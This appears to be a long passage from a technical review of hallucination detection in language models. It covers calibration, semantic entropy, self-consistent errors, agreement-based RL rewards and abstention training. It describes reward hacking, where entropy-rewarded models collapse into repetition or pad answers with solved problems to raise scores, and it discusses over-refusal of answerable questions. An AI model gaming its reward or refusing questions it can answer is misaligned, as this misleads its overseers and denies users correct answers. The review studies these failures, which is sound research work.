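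The theory predicts that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can estimate the distribution of its own answers, whether or not it can identify the correct one.

### How well the prediction holds

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two factual datasets (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA) and two mathematical ones (GSM8K's school problems and a set of competition-style problems). The models answered in a short phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after writing out their reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1.

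Base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated in nearly every case, including models with under a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A small model makes more mistakes, but its answers also vary more, so the share of its answers in the largest group still matches its accuracy.

A second experiment tested the proposed mechanism. The researchers trained small adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, which answers the model would give. Where the adapter predicted these well, the original model tended to be well calibrated. This result agrees with the theory, but the evidence is limited to 15 combinations of model and answer style on GSM8K.

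Even where calibration holds, it is an average over many questions. A calibrated model's confidence also reflects the text it learned from, including any misconceptions in that text. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore don't expect their theory to cover TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions. On that dataset, *The Confidence Manifold* reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes trained to recognize correct answers.

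### What changes when the model becomes an assistant

The assistant versions of the same models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a model's main answer to a certain kind of question is right 60% of the time and its only other answer is right 40% of the time. A calibrated model gives the main answer in 60% of samples, so it is right in $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of them. A model that always gives the main answer is right 60% of the time. Cross-entropy loss favours the calibrated model because it penalizes probabilities that are too high. A reward for correct answers favours the model that always gives the main answer, and a reward for agreement favours it even more strongly.

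Post-training usually has several stages, with different effects. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, again with cross-entropy loss. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a Mistral base model with two models derived from it, one given only supervised fine-tuning and the other given supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

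*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-4B trained on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while both DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The DPO training on trivia used an empty string as the rejected answer, so the model was never trained to prefer the right answer over a plausible wrong one. Other choices of rejected answer might harm calibration less. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after such training, but it does not rule it out.

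Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) seem to judge post-training more favourably in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*. They compared base and assistant versions of three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing, sampling 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts per task. The effective number of choices at each token fell in every case, by 6% to 82%, but the remaining uncertainty was more closely linked to differences in content.

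Cheng and colleagues converted each output into a vector and measured the semantic diversity of a prompt's outputs as the average distance between their vectors. They then estimated how diversity changes with uncertainty per token, after accounting for length and task. On a log-odds scale, the slope was 0.688 for base models and 2.011 for assistant models. An increase of one standard deviation in token uncertainty would therefore raise diversity from 0.20 to about 0.33 in a base model and about 0.65 in an assistant model.

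This result is compatible with the loss of calibration, because the two studies measure different relationships. Cheng and colleagues relate uncertainty about tokens to variety in content, and Nakkiran and colleagues relate variety in meaning to accuracy. Suppose an assistant model gives "G12D" in 95% of its samples on a kind of question where its main answer is right 60% of the time. The model is far too confident, even if all of its remaining uncertainty concerns the choice of protein rather than the choice of words. Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether the outputs were true, and distances between vectors can miss a difference in a single fact, as Hoche and colleagues found for sentence encoders.

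### When the model reasons before it answers

Chain-of-thought prompting makes a model write out its reasoning before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues expected this to break calibration, because a model usually cannot predict its answer before working through the problem. Base models that were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it, so a detector based on disagreement would raise false alarms. Assistant models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on harder problems.

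Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, looked specifically at wrong answers. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns reasoning on or off without changing any of their parameters, which rules out differences in size or training data as explanations. Althoubi sampled eight answers per question from the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks, then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide:

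$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a (n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number that give the wrong answer $a$. If a model gives four wrong answers and three of them are the same, $C$ is $6/12 = 0.5$. Turning reasoning on raised the average in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The increase was about as large when Althoubi compared only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode.

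Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%, and majority voting helped about as much as before relative to the room for improvement. However, the remaining errors are harder to detect because they show less of the disagreement a detector depends on. Reasoning can also reverse other confidence signals. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the final answer was a sign of correctness with reasoning off but of error with reasoning on.

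### Errors that a model repeats every time

Semantic entropy cannot catch self-consistent errors, a gap that Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how large the gap is.

For every question that a model got wrong at temperature zero, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They counted the mistake as a self-consistent error only if all 16 answers had the same meaning, which they tested with two-way entailment. All other mistakes were inconsistent errors.

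They did this for nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and on science questions (SciQ). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. As an invented example, if a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 8 self-consistent errors and a large one makes 8 of each, the self-consistent share rises from 21% to 50%.

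The low temperature probably makes these errors look more common than they would be in Farquhar and colleagues' set-up, which used temperature 1. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the first answer rises to 84%, and the chance that 15 samples all give it rises from about 0.5% to 8%.

Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on two sets of answers. Both sets had the same number of correct answers and the same number of mistakes, but the mistakes were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. The table shows the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

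| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True), the model's judgment of its own answer | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe, trained on trivia | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe, trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Across all four models and both datasets in this test, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The score can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary between samples while these errors hardly ever do, so the detector ranks the errors as safer than those answers. This failure follows largely from how the errors were defined, since Tan and colleagues selected them for their lack of variation.

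The probe results are more informative because a probe doesn't measure variation. Probes trained to recognize wrong answers still did much better than chance, but their AUROC was lower for self-consistent errors in every comparison. When a model repeats a mistake, its internal state seems to look more like its state when it is right. The drop was usually larger when the probe's training questions came from the other dataset, which is closer to how people would use a probe.

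Repeated errors also occur in code. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes three programs that Qwen3-8B wrote for the same task. The programs handled part of it differently, but all three left out the last element when counting steps. Because they behaved identically, the grouping step put them in one cluster, and semantic entropy indicated certainty in the faulty solution.

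How often agreement misleads depends on how difficult the questions are. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive but weak correlation between agreement and correctness, between 0.20 and 0.59 depending on the setting. On GPQA Diamond, when at least 80% of samples from the most consistent model agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. Althoubi identifies that model as GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI system, and notes that the data came from students on a graduate course who had not recorded the exact model versions. Some of the agreement was on an option's position in the list, since the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29 when the order of the options changed.

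### What a second model can add

If a model provides too little evidence of its own mistake, another model may provide more. Tan and colleagues found that different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

They used this in a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe trained on the verifier's internal state scores the risk that the answer is wrong. The system then combines this score with that of the probe on the first model:

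$$\text{score} = (1 - \lambda)\, s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{verifier}}$$

The researchers chose the weight $\lambda$ by testing values on held-out questions. The verifier only reads the answer, so neither model has to generate extra samples. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. When the training questions were trivia questions, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

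Part of the benefit comes from the verifier's greater knowledge. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best value of $\lambda$ was 1, so the smaller model's internal state added nothing. But a smaller verifier from another family also helped. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B scored slightly lower than the probe on Qwen2.5-7B (0.81 against 0.83), but combining them gave 0.85. This gain must come from the two probes making different mistakes.

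The 9.6% figure may be too optimistic as a general guide. Llama-3.1-70B is five times the size of the model it was compared with and presumably answers more questions correctly, which by itself reduces the overlap. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found in an exploratory check that confident errors often recurred across models from different providers. Models trained on the same public text can share its misconceptions, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is true.

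### False claims that build on earlier ones

In a long answer, each sentence depends on what came before. If a model gives the wrong birthplace in a biography, it may go on to invent a school there. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this snowballing in long answers from three model families, using Claude with web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported. In answers from Qwen3-8B that contained both kinds of claim, a claim was unsupported 29% of the time after a supported claim and 50% of the time after an unsupported one. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 74% and 80%. The larger model made unsupported claims less often, but its rate rose more after an unsupported claim than the smaller model's did.

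Chakrabarti then tested whether semantic entropy is as high for the later false claims in a run as for the first. For each unsupported claim, an entailment model classified 25 other answers to the same prompt as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The score was the entropy over these three categories. Across four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the score was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in the run. There were also nearly four times as many follow-on claims as first claims (10,900 against 2,858), although the ratio was only about two to one for the largest model.

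Chakrabarti's explanation is that the model treats its first invention as settled and continues fluently from there. To test this, he compared each model's probabilities with those of a larger model, which he calls the oracle. For a possible next token $x$, the disagreement is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_{\text{model}}(x) - \log p_{\text{oracle}}(x)$$

The model's uncertainty and the spread of $\delta$ both jump at the start of the first false claim. The uncertainty falls halfway back within one token, while the spread of $\delta$ takes about 3 to 5 tokens to do so. Calculating $\delta$ requires the oracle's probabilities, so samples from the first model alone are not enough. This is a further reason to think that a second model can provide information that resampling the first cannot.

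However, the semantic entropy result may have another explanation. The 25 comparison answers start again from the prompt, so they don't contain the first false claim. If 24 of them never mention the invented school and one contradicts it, the entropy is only 0.17, because nearly all of them fall into the "neither" category. A low score can therefore occur because most answers don't mention the claim, rather than because they agree with it. Farquhar and colleagues' slower procedure, which asks new questions about each claim, might avoid this problem. The test also left out true claims, so it doesn't show how many false ones a detector would miss at a given rate of false alarms.

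### Why a detector can stop working after further training

If post-training makes wrong answers more consistent, it also weakens detectors that depend on inconsistency. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this in five pairs of base and assistant models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 22,267 factual questions. They counted wrong answers that a model gave an average token probability of at least 0.95. The base models made 38 to 104 of these errors, and the assistant models made 560 to 2,061. The prompt format explains some of the increase, but when three assistant models received the same plain prompts as their base versions, they still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors.

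Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers for each of the assistant models' confident errors, and in 68% of cases the model kept giving the same false answer. They report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but 0.51, close to chance, on assistant models.

The figure of 0.51 cannot hold for assistant models in general. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across the six models that Farquhar and colleagues tested in 2024, all of which were chat models. Huang and colleagues say they drew their extra samples for the confident errors, so their figure may apply mainly to cases where the model was already very sure. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which reduces variation. The safer conclusion is that post-training creates a large group of errors that semantic entropy cannot detect, but that semantic entropy still detects many others.

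Longer preference training made the problem worse. DPO minimizes $-\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\Delta$ measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer over the rejected one. This loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so training can reduce it by making the model more certain without teaching it anything new about the facts. When Huang and colleagues trained a Mistral model with DPO for eight passes through the data, its confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409, and its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. Developers would normally use fewer passes, and limiting the growth of $\Delta$ prevented most of the damage.

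A developer therefore can't assume that a detector tested on one version of a model will work on the next, even if the next version is more accurate. In the invented example used earlier to compare thresholds, a model gave 40 wrong answers out of 100, and 8 of them had an entropy of zero. Suppose further training reduces the wrong answers to 30, but 20 of those have an entropy of zero. Even at its most sensitive setting, the detector would miss 20 errors instead of 8. It would probably raise fewer false alarms, since correct answers would vary less, but a user who relied on the absence of a warning would be worse off. Training can also aim to strengthen the link between agreement and truth, as Yu and colleagues attempt by rewarding agreement only among correct answers.

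## What happens when agreement alone is rewarded in training?

Yu and colleagues' method requires an answer key. In a simpler design without one, the model answers a question several times, and each answer earns a reward that depends on how many of the others share its meaning. This training makes the model more consistent, but whether it also makes the model more accurate depends mostly on how often its most common answer is right.

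### From cluster shares to rewards

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, introduced a method of this kind called entropy minimized policy optimization (EMPO). It handles each training question as follows:

1. The model writes a group of $G$ answers, 7 for mathematics and 12 for other subjects.
2. A clustering step groups them by the meaning of the final answer and ignores the reasoning before it.
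3. Each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ equal to its cluster's share of the group.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group to get an advantage, $A_i$.
5. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The last two steps come from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO normally uses a correctness-only reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

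Suppose five of ten samples give a wrong answer A, four give the right answer B, and one gives a different wrong answer. The rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and their mean over the ten samples is 0.42. A's reward is above the mean and B's is just below it, so training makes the wrong answer A more likely and the right answer less likely.

Test-time reinforcement learning (*TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder reward. An answer gets 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows the advantages each reward would produce in the example.

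| Reward | A (wrong, 5 samples) | B (right, 4 samples) | C (wrong, 1 sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster share (EMPO) | +0.69 | −0.17 | −2.74 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Correctness only | −0.82 | +1.22 | −0.82 |

EMPO mainly discourages the rarest answer, so at first it barely penalizes B. But if C disappears and the next group has six A answers and four B answers, B's advantage drops to −1.22.

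### When the most common answer is right

The mean reward of 0.42 equals $0.5^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.1^2$, the chance that two random draws from the group agree. In general, EMPO's average reward is $\sum_m p_m^2$, where $p_m$ is the share of answers in cluster $m$. The reward reaches its maximum of 1, and semantic entropy is zero, when all the answers have the same meaning, even if they are wrong.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analysed a range of rewards computed from a model's own outputs, including those used in EMPO and TTRL. They conclude that all of these rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, making its preferred answers more dominant. Sharpening helps if the model's initial confidence matches correctness and fails badly if it doesn't. A reward based on agreement therefore helps only if the most common answer is usually right.

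*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons a vote can go wrong. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a different answer may win the vote by chance. For example, if the model gives B with probability 0.5, A with 0.4 and C with 0.1, A will still get more votes than B in about 30% of groups of ten samples. Taking more samples reduces this second problem, and TTRL uses 64 for each vote. But it makes the first problem slightly worse, because when the most probable answer is wrong, a larger sample selects it more reliably.

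As a safeguard, EMPO trains only on questions whose semantic entropy lies between two limits. Above the upper limit, the answers are too scattered to trust. Below the lower one, Zhang and colleagues consider more training redundant and likely to cause overconfidence. The worked example has an entropy of 0.94, out of a maximum of 2.30 for ten samples, so a filter that keeps moderate cases would probably include it. The lower limit might stop training on this question before every answer became A. But the filter measures only how spread out the answers are, so it can't favour B.

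### Gains without an answer key

Despite this risk, the reported gains in mathematics are large. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20,000 problems without their answers, and its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 48.1%. Training with GRPO, which used the answers, reached 46.8%. Mathematics may suit the method because a calculation can go wrong in many ways, so wrong answers often differ from each other while right ones match. But Althoubi found that the wrong answers of reasoning models often matched too, so it is risky to rely on this pattern.

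The results on other subjects are harder to interpret. After training on 18,000 questions from fields such as physics and economics, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. GRPO with answers reached 54.5%. Without any training, the model scored 46.8% when the prompt included five worked examples. On GPQA, the model improved from 15.9% to 28.8%, but guessing among the four options would score 25%. The untrained model probably often failed to give its answer in the required form, and learning to do so would account for part of the gain.

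Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions, again without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school competition with 30 problems in the test set. Its GPQA score fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. In some experiments, the trained model also did better than a majority vote of the original model. This couldn't happen if training only taught the model to repeat the original majority answer to each question. The model must also have learned things from some questions that helped it answer others, which improved the later votes.

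To see what EMPO had changed, Zhang and colleagues let the models attempt each problem many times. The trained model found a correct answer more often than the original when each had 16 or 32 attempts, but with many more attempts the original caught up and sometimes overtook it. GRPO with answer keys showed the same pattern, so both methods seem mainly to increase how often a model produces solutions it could already find.

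### Rewarding certainty about tokens

Some related methods skip the clustering and reward the model for being sure of each token. RENT, from Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, uses the negative of the average token entropy:

$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $H(p_t)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for token $t$. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Intuitor, which instead rewards "self-certainty", a measure of how far those probabilities are from giving every token an equal chance. Neither reward distinguishes doubt about wording from doubt about meaning.

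Prabhudesai and colleagues compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 76.2 | 11.0 | 31.1 |
| Random, 0 or 1 | 77.4 | 15.6 | 34.2 |
| Correct answer format | 77.4 | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 82.2 | 17.2 | 34.6 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 78.3 | 20.0 | 33.7 |
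| Low token entropy (RENT) | 82.3 | 27.0 | 36.5 |

On MATH500, rewarding agreement with the majority vote gained 6 points and a random reward gained about 1, so agreement carried information. On GPQA, the random reward did almost as well as the majority vote. Claims about this kind of training therefore need a comparison with a meaningless reward, at least for Qwen models.

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the least training data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single problem for ten steps, lowering token entropy directly. Its average on six mathematics, logic and coding benchmarks rose from 29.2% to 51.1%. A model can hardly learn that much from one problem, and Gao and colleagues describe the method as shaping the model's distribution rather than learning.

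The headline figure is also close to a best case. Average scores on the mathematics benchmarks could vary by a factor of two between runs that differed only in their random seed, and the researchers chose a sampling temperature that gave high peak scores. They also needed graded answers to select the problem, because they wanted one that the model got right only some of the time.

### Overconfidence and collapse

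In Gao and colleagues' experiments, mathematical accuracy peaked at around step ten of training and then declined while the entropy kept falling. They call this overconfidence. The method also hurt a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, lowering its average from 49.3% to 44.5%.

Every reward of this kind that He and colleagues tested produced the same rise and fall. The timing of the collapse depended more on the original model than on the training settings. Yuxin Zuo, the first author of *TTRL*, also co-wrote this later study, so the criticism doesn't come only from outsiders.

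Some failures are cruder than a preference for the wrong answer. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it has low entropy. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded low token entropy in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model ended up writing the same character whatever the prompt. The reward they proposed also failed when a fixed copy of the original model calculated it. After about 100 updates, the model had learned to raise its score by adding an unrelated problem that it had already solved. Letting the current model calculate the reward prevented this in their test.

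EMPO depends on the quality of its clustering. Zhang and colleagues first used DeBERTa to cluster answers to the general questions, but the model being trained often earned reward without improving. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to compare answers, worked better. EMPO also failed to converge on Llama 3 base models because their initial answers were too inconsistent. It worked on versions already trained to follow instructions.

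*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the failure that matters most for hallucination, in which a false but popular answer wins the vote, gets the reward and wins by a larger margin in the next round. The paper proposes checking answers with an outside tool, which can overturn the majority. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of such methods by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), makes the broader point that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence.

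A wrong vote doesn't always do harm, however. He and colleagues found that training on small, specialized datasets could avoid collapse even when the model's initial preference was wrong on every question. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) proposes that the effect depends on whether the errors in the votes across a whole batch of questions share a component, because unrelated errors can largely cancel out when the updates are combined. When label-free training works is still unsettled, according to the paper.

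This defence is probably stronger for reasoning than for facts. Practice at working step by step can improve answers to many problems, including ones where the vote was wrong. But questions about other drugs don't correct a model that has become more certain of the false claim that sotorasib targets G12D.

### Lower entropy in a model that reads images

Semantic entropy can also guide training without serving as the reward. *DEEPO* (Zhuang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way for models that answer questions about images and videos, while still rewarding correct answers and formatting. It starts from a weakness of GRPO. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. With ordinary GRPO, this happened in 12% of groups in the lowest tenth of semantic entropy and 63% of groups in the highest tenth.

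When a question's entropy is high, DEEPO gives the model the beginning of a worked solution, without the final answer, and lets it continue. If this attempt succeeds, the failed answers get negative advantages. DEEPO also corrects tokens in failed answers more strongly if the model wrote them confidently. The table compares results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three hallucination benchmarks, where higher scores are better. In POPE, for instance, the model must say whether particular objects appear in a picture.

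| Training | POPE | VideoHallucer | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 52.2 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 83.7 | 52.0 | 68.6 |
| DEEPO | 85.8 | 57.6 | 69.7 |

Zhuang and colleagues also measured semantic entropy on HallusionBench and on MMStar, a general reasoning test, after removing the multiple-choice options. On both tests, DEEPO had the lowest entropy and was more accurate than the other training methods, so its lower entropy came with fewer false answers.

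That doesn't mean the lower entropy caused the improvement. DAPO, another reinforcement learning method in the comparison, raised entropy above the untrained model's on both tests and still improved accuracy, from 64.1 to 66.1 on HallusionBench and from 53.9 to 55.9 on MMStar. The entropy trigger made only a modest difference. When hints were given at the same rate but on randomly chosen questions, the model scored 85.1 on POPE and 69.3 on HallusionBench.

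Zhuang and colleagues point out that a confidently wrong model would also have low entropy, so a fall in entropy shows less guessing only if accuracy holds up. The trigger for DEEPO's hints has the same limitation. If the model always gets a question wrong in the same way, DEEPO gives no hint, and the group of identical failures provides no training signal.

### How an arbitrary error becomes a repeated one

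Reasoning scores can't show whether a model has become better at signalling its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues did not measure calibration or test EMPO on short factual questions like those in TriviaQA. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) criticizes label-free methods for focusing on correctness without an explicit calibration objective, and proposes a method that trains both.

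Encouragingly, Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty separated right from wrong answers on MATH500 better after Intuitor training than after GRPO. But Intuitor also raised self-certainty overall, so the score may resemble the inflated one described earlier, which ranks answers well but is too high for wrong ones. The test also measured certainty about tokens in mathematics, whereas a reward for agreement in meaning acts directly on the variation that semantic entropy measures.

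As described earlier, further training can make a model more accurate but its detector less useful. An invented example shows how a reward for agreement could do this. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer 80% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 20%. On the remaining 30, it gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 50% and another wrong answer 20%. On average, it gets 65 questions right. Semantic entropy is 0.50 for each of the 70 easier questions and 1.03 for each of the 30 harder ones, so a detector with a threshold between those values flags all the harder questions. On average, it catches 21 wrong answers, misses 14 and flags 9 right ones.

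Now suppose training on agreement continues until the model always gives the answer that was most common before training. It gets 70 questions right, and its wrong answers fall from 35 to 30. But the entropy is zero on every question, so the detector flags none of the 30. In practice, training may stop earlier or change which answer is most common, so the effect could be smaller.

Before training, a user who asked one of the 30 harder questions several times would have gotten different answers, some of them right. After training, the user would get the same wrong answer every time, so the confabulation has become a self-consistent error.

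## Can a model be trained to state its doubt or decline to answer?

Rewarding a model for agreement between its answers removes variation that a user could have taken as a warning. A model can instead be trained to report this variation, with most of it left in place. A user who asks once then learns roughly what ten samples would have shown. The model may decline to answer, add a hedge such as "probably", or state its confidence as a number.

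### Fine-tuning on refusals

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues used semantic entropy for this purpose in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024). They worked with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and took 2,000 training questions from each of four datasets, without the passages that some of the datasets supply. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each question, the model writes one standard answer at temperature 0.1 and ten more at temperature 1.
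2. An entailment model groups the ten answers by meaning, which gives the semantic entropy.
3. If the entropy is above a threshold, the training target for that question becomes "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, the target is the model's own standard answer.
4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write these targets.

Creating the targets doesn't require an answer key, although the researchers used one to choose the threshold. A low-entropy answer stays in the training data even if it is false. If a model answers "G12D" ten times out of ten, training would therefore reinforce that answer.

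Tjandra and colleagues compared their method with two from *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023). In the first, also called R-Tuning, the model answers each training question once, and the researchers check its answer against a key. They then fine-tune the model on the correct answer to each question, followed by "I am sure" if the model got it right and "I am unsure" if it got it wrong. The second method, R-Tuning-U, replaces the key with the entropy of ten sampled answers and marks the half of the questions with the highest entropy as unsure. However, it computes entropy over strings of words, so different wordings of the same answer count as uncertainty.

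For their comparison, Tjandra and colleagues changed both methods so that the uncertain questions received a refusal. They also needed a score that penalizes a model for refusing too much. If a model gets $C$ of $N$ questions right and $I$ wrong, and declines the rest, its accuracy-engagement distance is

$$AED = \frac{\sqrt{I^2 + (N-C)^2}}{\sqrt{2}\,N}$$

The table shows average distances, so lower is better. A model that gets everything right scores 0, one that declines everything scores 0.71, and one that gets everything wrong scores 1. The last two columns use semantic entropy with different entailment models.

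| Test | No training | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | DeBERTa | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, same dataset | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.411 | 0.364 |
| Short answers, same dataset | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
| Sentences, new dataset | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.432 | 0.406 |
| Short answers, new dataset | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.482 | 0.473 |

The paper claims to reduce hallucination rates by up to 30.1%, but that figure is the drop in this distance from R-Tuning-U to the new method on sentence answers (0.521 to 0.364), where counting strings works worst. Compared with no training, the drop is 4% on sentence answers and 8% on short answers. With DeBERTa as the entailment model, training made sentence answers slightly worse. Tjandra and colleagues suspect that small adapters and a small training set limited the gains.

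The distance is also not a hallucination rate, because it can rise when a model gives fewer false answers. The model in the earlier example gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong, and its distance is 0.40. If it declines 50 of the questions and gets 40 right and 10 wrong, the distance rises to 0.43.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues also compared training with checking afterwards. They took a model with ordinary fine-tuning, sampled ten answers to each test question, and used the share of the most common answer as its confidence. R-Tuning-U did better on average precision, a measure that is high when a model's most confident answers are right. On factual questions about subjects left out of training, LLaMA-13B scored 80.9 with R-Tuning-U and 69.1 with sampling. The researchers call this result surprising because sampling measures uncertainty on the test question itself, while R-Tuning-U learned about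 uncertainty only from the training questions. The difference is partly because R-Tuning-U also made the answers more accurate, which raises average precision by itself.

### When a model declines too often

Training on refusals can teach a model to decline questions that it would have answered correctly, which is called over-refusal. This section uses the term only in that sense. Safety research, including *OR-Bench* (2024), also uses it for rejecting a harmless request, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods, because it resembles a dangerous one.

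Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that training a model to refuse questions it had answered incorrectly lowered accuracy from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. They propose two causes. Some questions look nearly identical in the model's hidden states, but one has an answer as its training target and the other has a refusal, so the model learns to refuse both. Fine-tuning also changes which questions the model can answer, so some refusal targets become outdated. In a trial run with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fine-tuning raised the probability the model gave the right option on 69% of the questions where it had initially been below 0.5.

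Agreement between sampled answers helps with the first cause. For open-ended questions, Zhu and colleagues convert ten answers into vectors and measure their average similarity. They keep a refusal as the target only where the model is usually wrong and its answers are most scattered, and keep an answer only where the model is usually right and most consistent. For the second cause, they drop refusals for questions on which the trial run improved the model. This selection reduces over-refusal but allows more hallucination, because a question that the model always gets wrong in the same way has consistent answers and is therefore among the last to receive a refusal.

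One can measure over-refusal by recording how the model answered before training. In the example with 100 questions, the model declined 20 of the 60 it would have got right, an over-refusal rate of 33%, and 30 of the 40 it would have got wrong, which avoided 75% of its errors. Both numbers are needed because a model could avoid every error by declining everything, or eliminate over-refusal by declining nothing. Zhu and colleagues combine the two concerns in a single Truthful Helpfulness Score, while *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses paired tasks to test both over- and under-abstention.

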